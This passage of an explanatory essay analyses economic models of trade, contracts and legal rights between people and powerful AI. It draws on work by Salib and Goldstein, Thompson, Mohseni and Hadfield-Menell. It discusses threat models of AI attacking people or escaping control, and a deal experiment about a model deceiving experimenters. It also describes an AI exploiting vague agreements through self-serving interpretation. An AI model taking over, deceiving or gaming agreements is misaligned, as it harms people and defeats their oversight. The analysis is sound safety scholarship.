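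Smaller contracts are easier to enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. They therefore want capable AIs to have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already do. They would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private.

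An AI with these rights would have the same reason as any trader to find out what people want. People could also use the prices it paid to learn which of their skills it still needed.

The case for peace through trade depends on how much the AI values later trades. If it values them less than earlier ones, the total value of trading can be too small to outweigh an attack, however many trades there are. Salib and Goldstein leave this discounting out of their simple model and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 to each side. Trade is worth more than an attack only if the reduction is below 0.06%, which could be realistic if people and AIs traded many times a day.

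The model also assumes that neither side knows when trade will end. If they knew, each would have reason to attack just before the last trade, much as some language models stopped cooperating in the final round of a game. Even when trade is worth more than conflict, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help here, because granting them would show the AI that people intend to cooperate.

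An AI that owned property could use it to become more powerful. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs from investing in weapons and political influence, and from improving themselves without human oversight. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people.

In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each more than 40%. But suppose the AI had a 95% chance of winning and war would destroy only 5%. The AI could then expect about 90% from fighting, and people about 5%. Peace would still be better for both, but people might get little more than 5%.

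Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if an AI needs nothing from people and could defeat them at almost no cost. They expect this to require an extremely powerful AI, because people may keep a comparative advantage in some work for a long time. Mohseni replies that the gains from trade shrink to nothing as the AI stops depending on people. If so, the rights would stop protecting people when they most needed protection.

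### Who is bound by a deal?

Researchers have begun to test small deals with existing models. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters. In some versions, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deals more than 75% of the time, but offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objections to Fish.

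An AI also has reason to doubt such offers, because researchers often test models in invented situations. Lukas Finnveden and two colleagues have proposed that companies mark real offers with a signal they never use falsely, and compensate models they deceive during safety tests. A company that started doing this now would have a record of honesty by the time it needed a more powerful AI to believe it.

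It is also unclear whom a deal would bind. A promise made in one conversation may not affect what the same model does in another. A company may replace the model within a year, and its successor may have different goals and no memory of the agreement. The AI that grows stronger may therefore never have made the agreement. An agreement with the company could cover future models, but only if the company could still control them.

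### When the stronger side pays first

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) shows how people might trade with a superintelligence that they cannot punish and that cares nothing for them. If it pays in advance, they don't need to trust it. In the model, people first decide whether to produce a large surplus or only what they need themselves. The superintelligence can then steal from them, trade with them or ignore them.

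Suppose an AI gets 100 from stealing people's surplus, 60 from buying it, 45 from ignoring people, and 5 from stealing when they have no surplus. If people produce a surplus, the AI steals it, so they produce only what they need, which leaves the AI little to take. But the AI can pay them now to produce a surplus for it later. It will do this if it values later goods at 75% or more of immediate ones, since 75% of 60 is 45. If it is less patient, it ignores them.

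In Thompson's model, people deliver what they promised because otherwise the AI would take what little they have. For the deal to work, the AI has to know what payment would persuade them to produce more, so even a very powerful AI has some reason to learn what people want.

This reason weakens as the AI learns to manage without people. If ignoring them were worth 58, the AI would have to value later goods at about 97% of immediate ones for dealing with them to be worthwhile. At 60, no amount of patience would make it worthwhile. Thompson also assumes that people who are ignored can still support themselves, which might not be true if the AI wanted their land. Handing over goods first helps only if the AI can't take them back, which is true of food that people have eaten but not of a power station.

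Thompson argues that patience matters in other situations too. A patient AI that ruled people permanently would restrain itself, like Olson's stationary bandit. Some researchers hope that short-sighted AIs would be safer because they would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown, but Thompson warns that such AIs might take resources in more harmful ways.

Paying people in advance protects them from theft, but it doesn't stop their terms from getting worse. If the robots at the data centre lower the technicians' fair wage to 15, the AI can pay them every morning before work and still pay only 15.

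### Leverage belongs to those who can't be replaced

Even an AI that depends heavily on human work may pay little to the people who do it. Theorem 8 in Mohseni concerns an AI that can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups. Suppose an AI needs one factory, worth 50 to it, and either of two towns could run it. Before AI, each town had 30, but a town without the contract would now have only 10. If one town asks for 40, the other can ask for 39 and win the contract. They undercut each other until the price reaches 10, and both end up worse off than before AI.

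The towns could ask for much more by bargaining together, as workers in a union do, but only if the AI couldn't go to a third town.

Governments could gain leverage over AI by controlling advanced chips, because few companies can make them. Mohseni's theorem implies that this leverage protects whoever controls the chips. In one of his examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI needs. Even if the AI doesn't care about anyone, this group stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92% independent. For the other 95% to be better off when the AI is half independent, its care for them must be 0.81.

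The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the 95% have less bargaining weight than the small group and lose more if bargaining fails. If they matched the small group on both counts, they would not need the AI to care about them at that point. Otherwise, they would have to hope that the small group used its leverage on their behalf.

### A representative for everyone

People might do better if each had a personal AI to negotiate for them. It could read contracts they don't have time to read and compare offers from many companies. Someone who dislikes haggling would no longer have to accept worse terms for that reason.

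Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks such representatives would help a little but wouldn't solve the problem, because companies and governments would have them too. A person with a cheap model would face a company that could spend far more on computing. Today, even the largest company relies on human brains, so one clever person can sometimes outwit it. That may change when AI does the company's thinking.

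A company could also run thousands of AIs that share its aims and its information, while personal AIs would serve people with different wishes and might struggle to work together. Kulveit suspects that people would also need something like a state whose purpose was to keep its citizens powerful.

A representative can't create leverage that its client doesn't have. In the data centre with robots, cooperation adds only 10 units to what the two sides could get separately. With a skilled representative, a technician who would otherwise have to accept any offer might win half of that, or 5 units a day. Representatives might help more by getting people who could replace one another to bargain together instead of undercutting each other.

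Current models predict individual tastes only moderately well, so representatives would also have to ask their clients what they want and keep the answers secret from the other side.

### What a contract leaves out

Suppose an early agreement guaranteed people 20% of all resources. It would be fairly easy to check whether people received their share. But the agreement wouldn't cover whether an AI could fill the night sky with satellites. Perhaps nobody thought to mention the sky, or people came to care about it only after it had changed. An agreement to keep people "at least as well off as before" would cover the sky, but someone would have to decide how much its loss mattered.

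Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare such contracts with the goals developers give AI. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room may knock over a vase in its way. A human worker would walk round the vase, although her contract doesn't mention it either. She knows her employer wouldn't want it broken, and that her colleagues or a court could hold her responsible.

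The worker fills the gap in her contract by modelling what her employer wants. An AI bound by an early agreement would similarly have to model what people later want, and it might use this knowledge against them. If it wanted the satellites, it could look for the interpretation of the agreement that people were least likely to challenge.

More detailed terms would leave less room for this, but they would also adapt less to changes in people's preferences. So it may matter more to settle who decides when an agreement is unclear. Economists such as Oliver Hart treat ownership as the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. If an elected body had that right over an AI and could enforce its decisions, the AI would have a continuing reason to learn what that body wanted, but the body would need its own reasons to learn what everyone else wanted.

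Someone must also enforce the decisions. Courts can do this while people are strong enough to back them. If AIs owned property, courts could fine them or bar them from certain kinds of trade. Salib and Goldstein think the penalty should depend on how much a violation would help an AI escape control, since the violation might do no harm at first. Thompson studies the harder case in which no outside party is strong enough to enforce a contract.

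Mohseni argues that once people have lost their leverage, law can protect them only if another AI or a constraint inside the AI enforces it. Another AI would need some reason to take people's side, and a constraint that reliably made an AI keep its word would be a form of alignment. Either would also have to keep up with what people wanted, because an enforcer that only checked whether people got their 20% would never object to the satellites.
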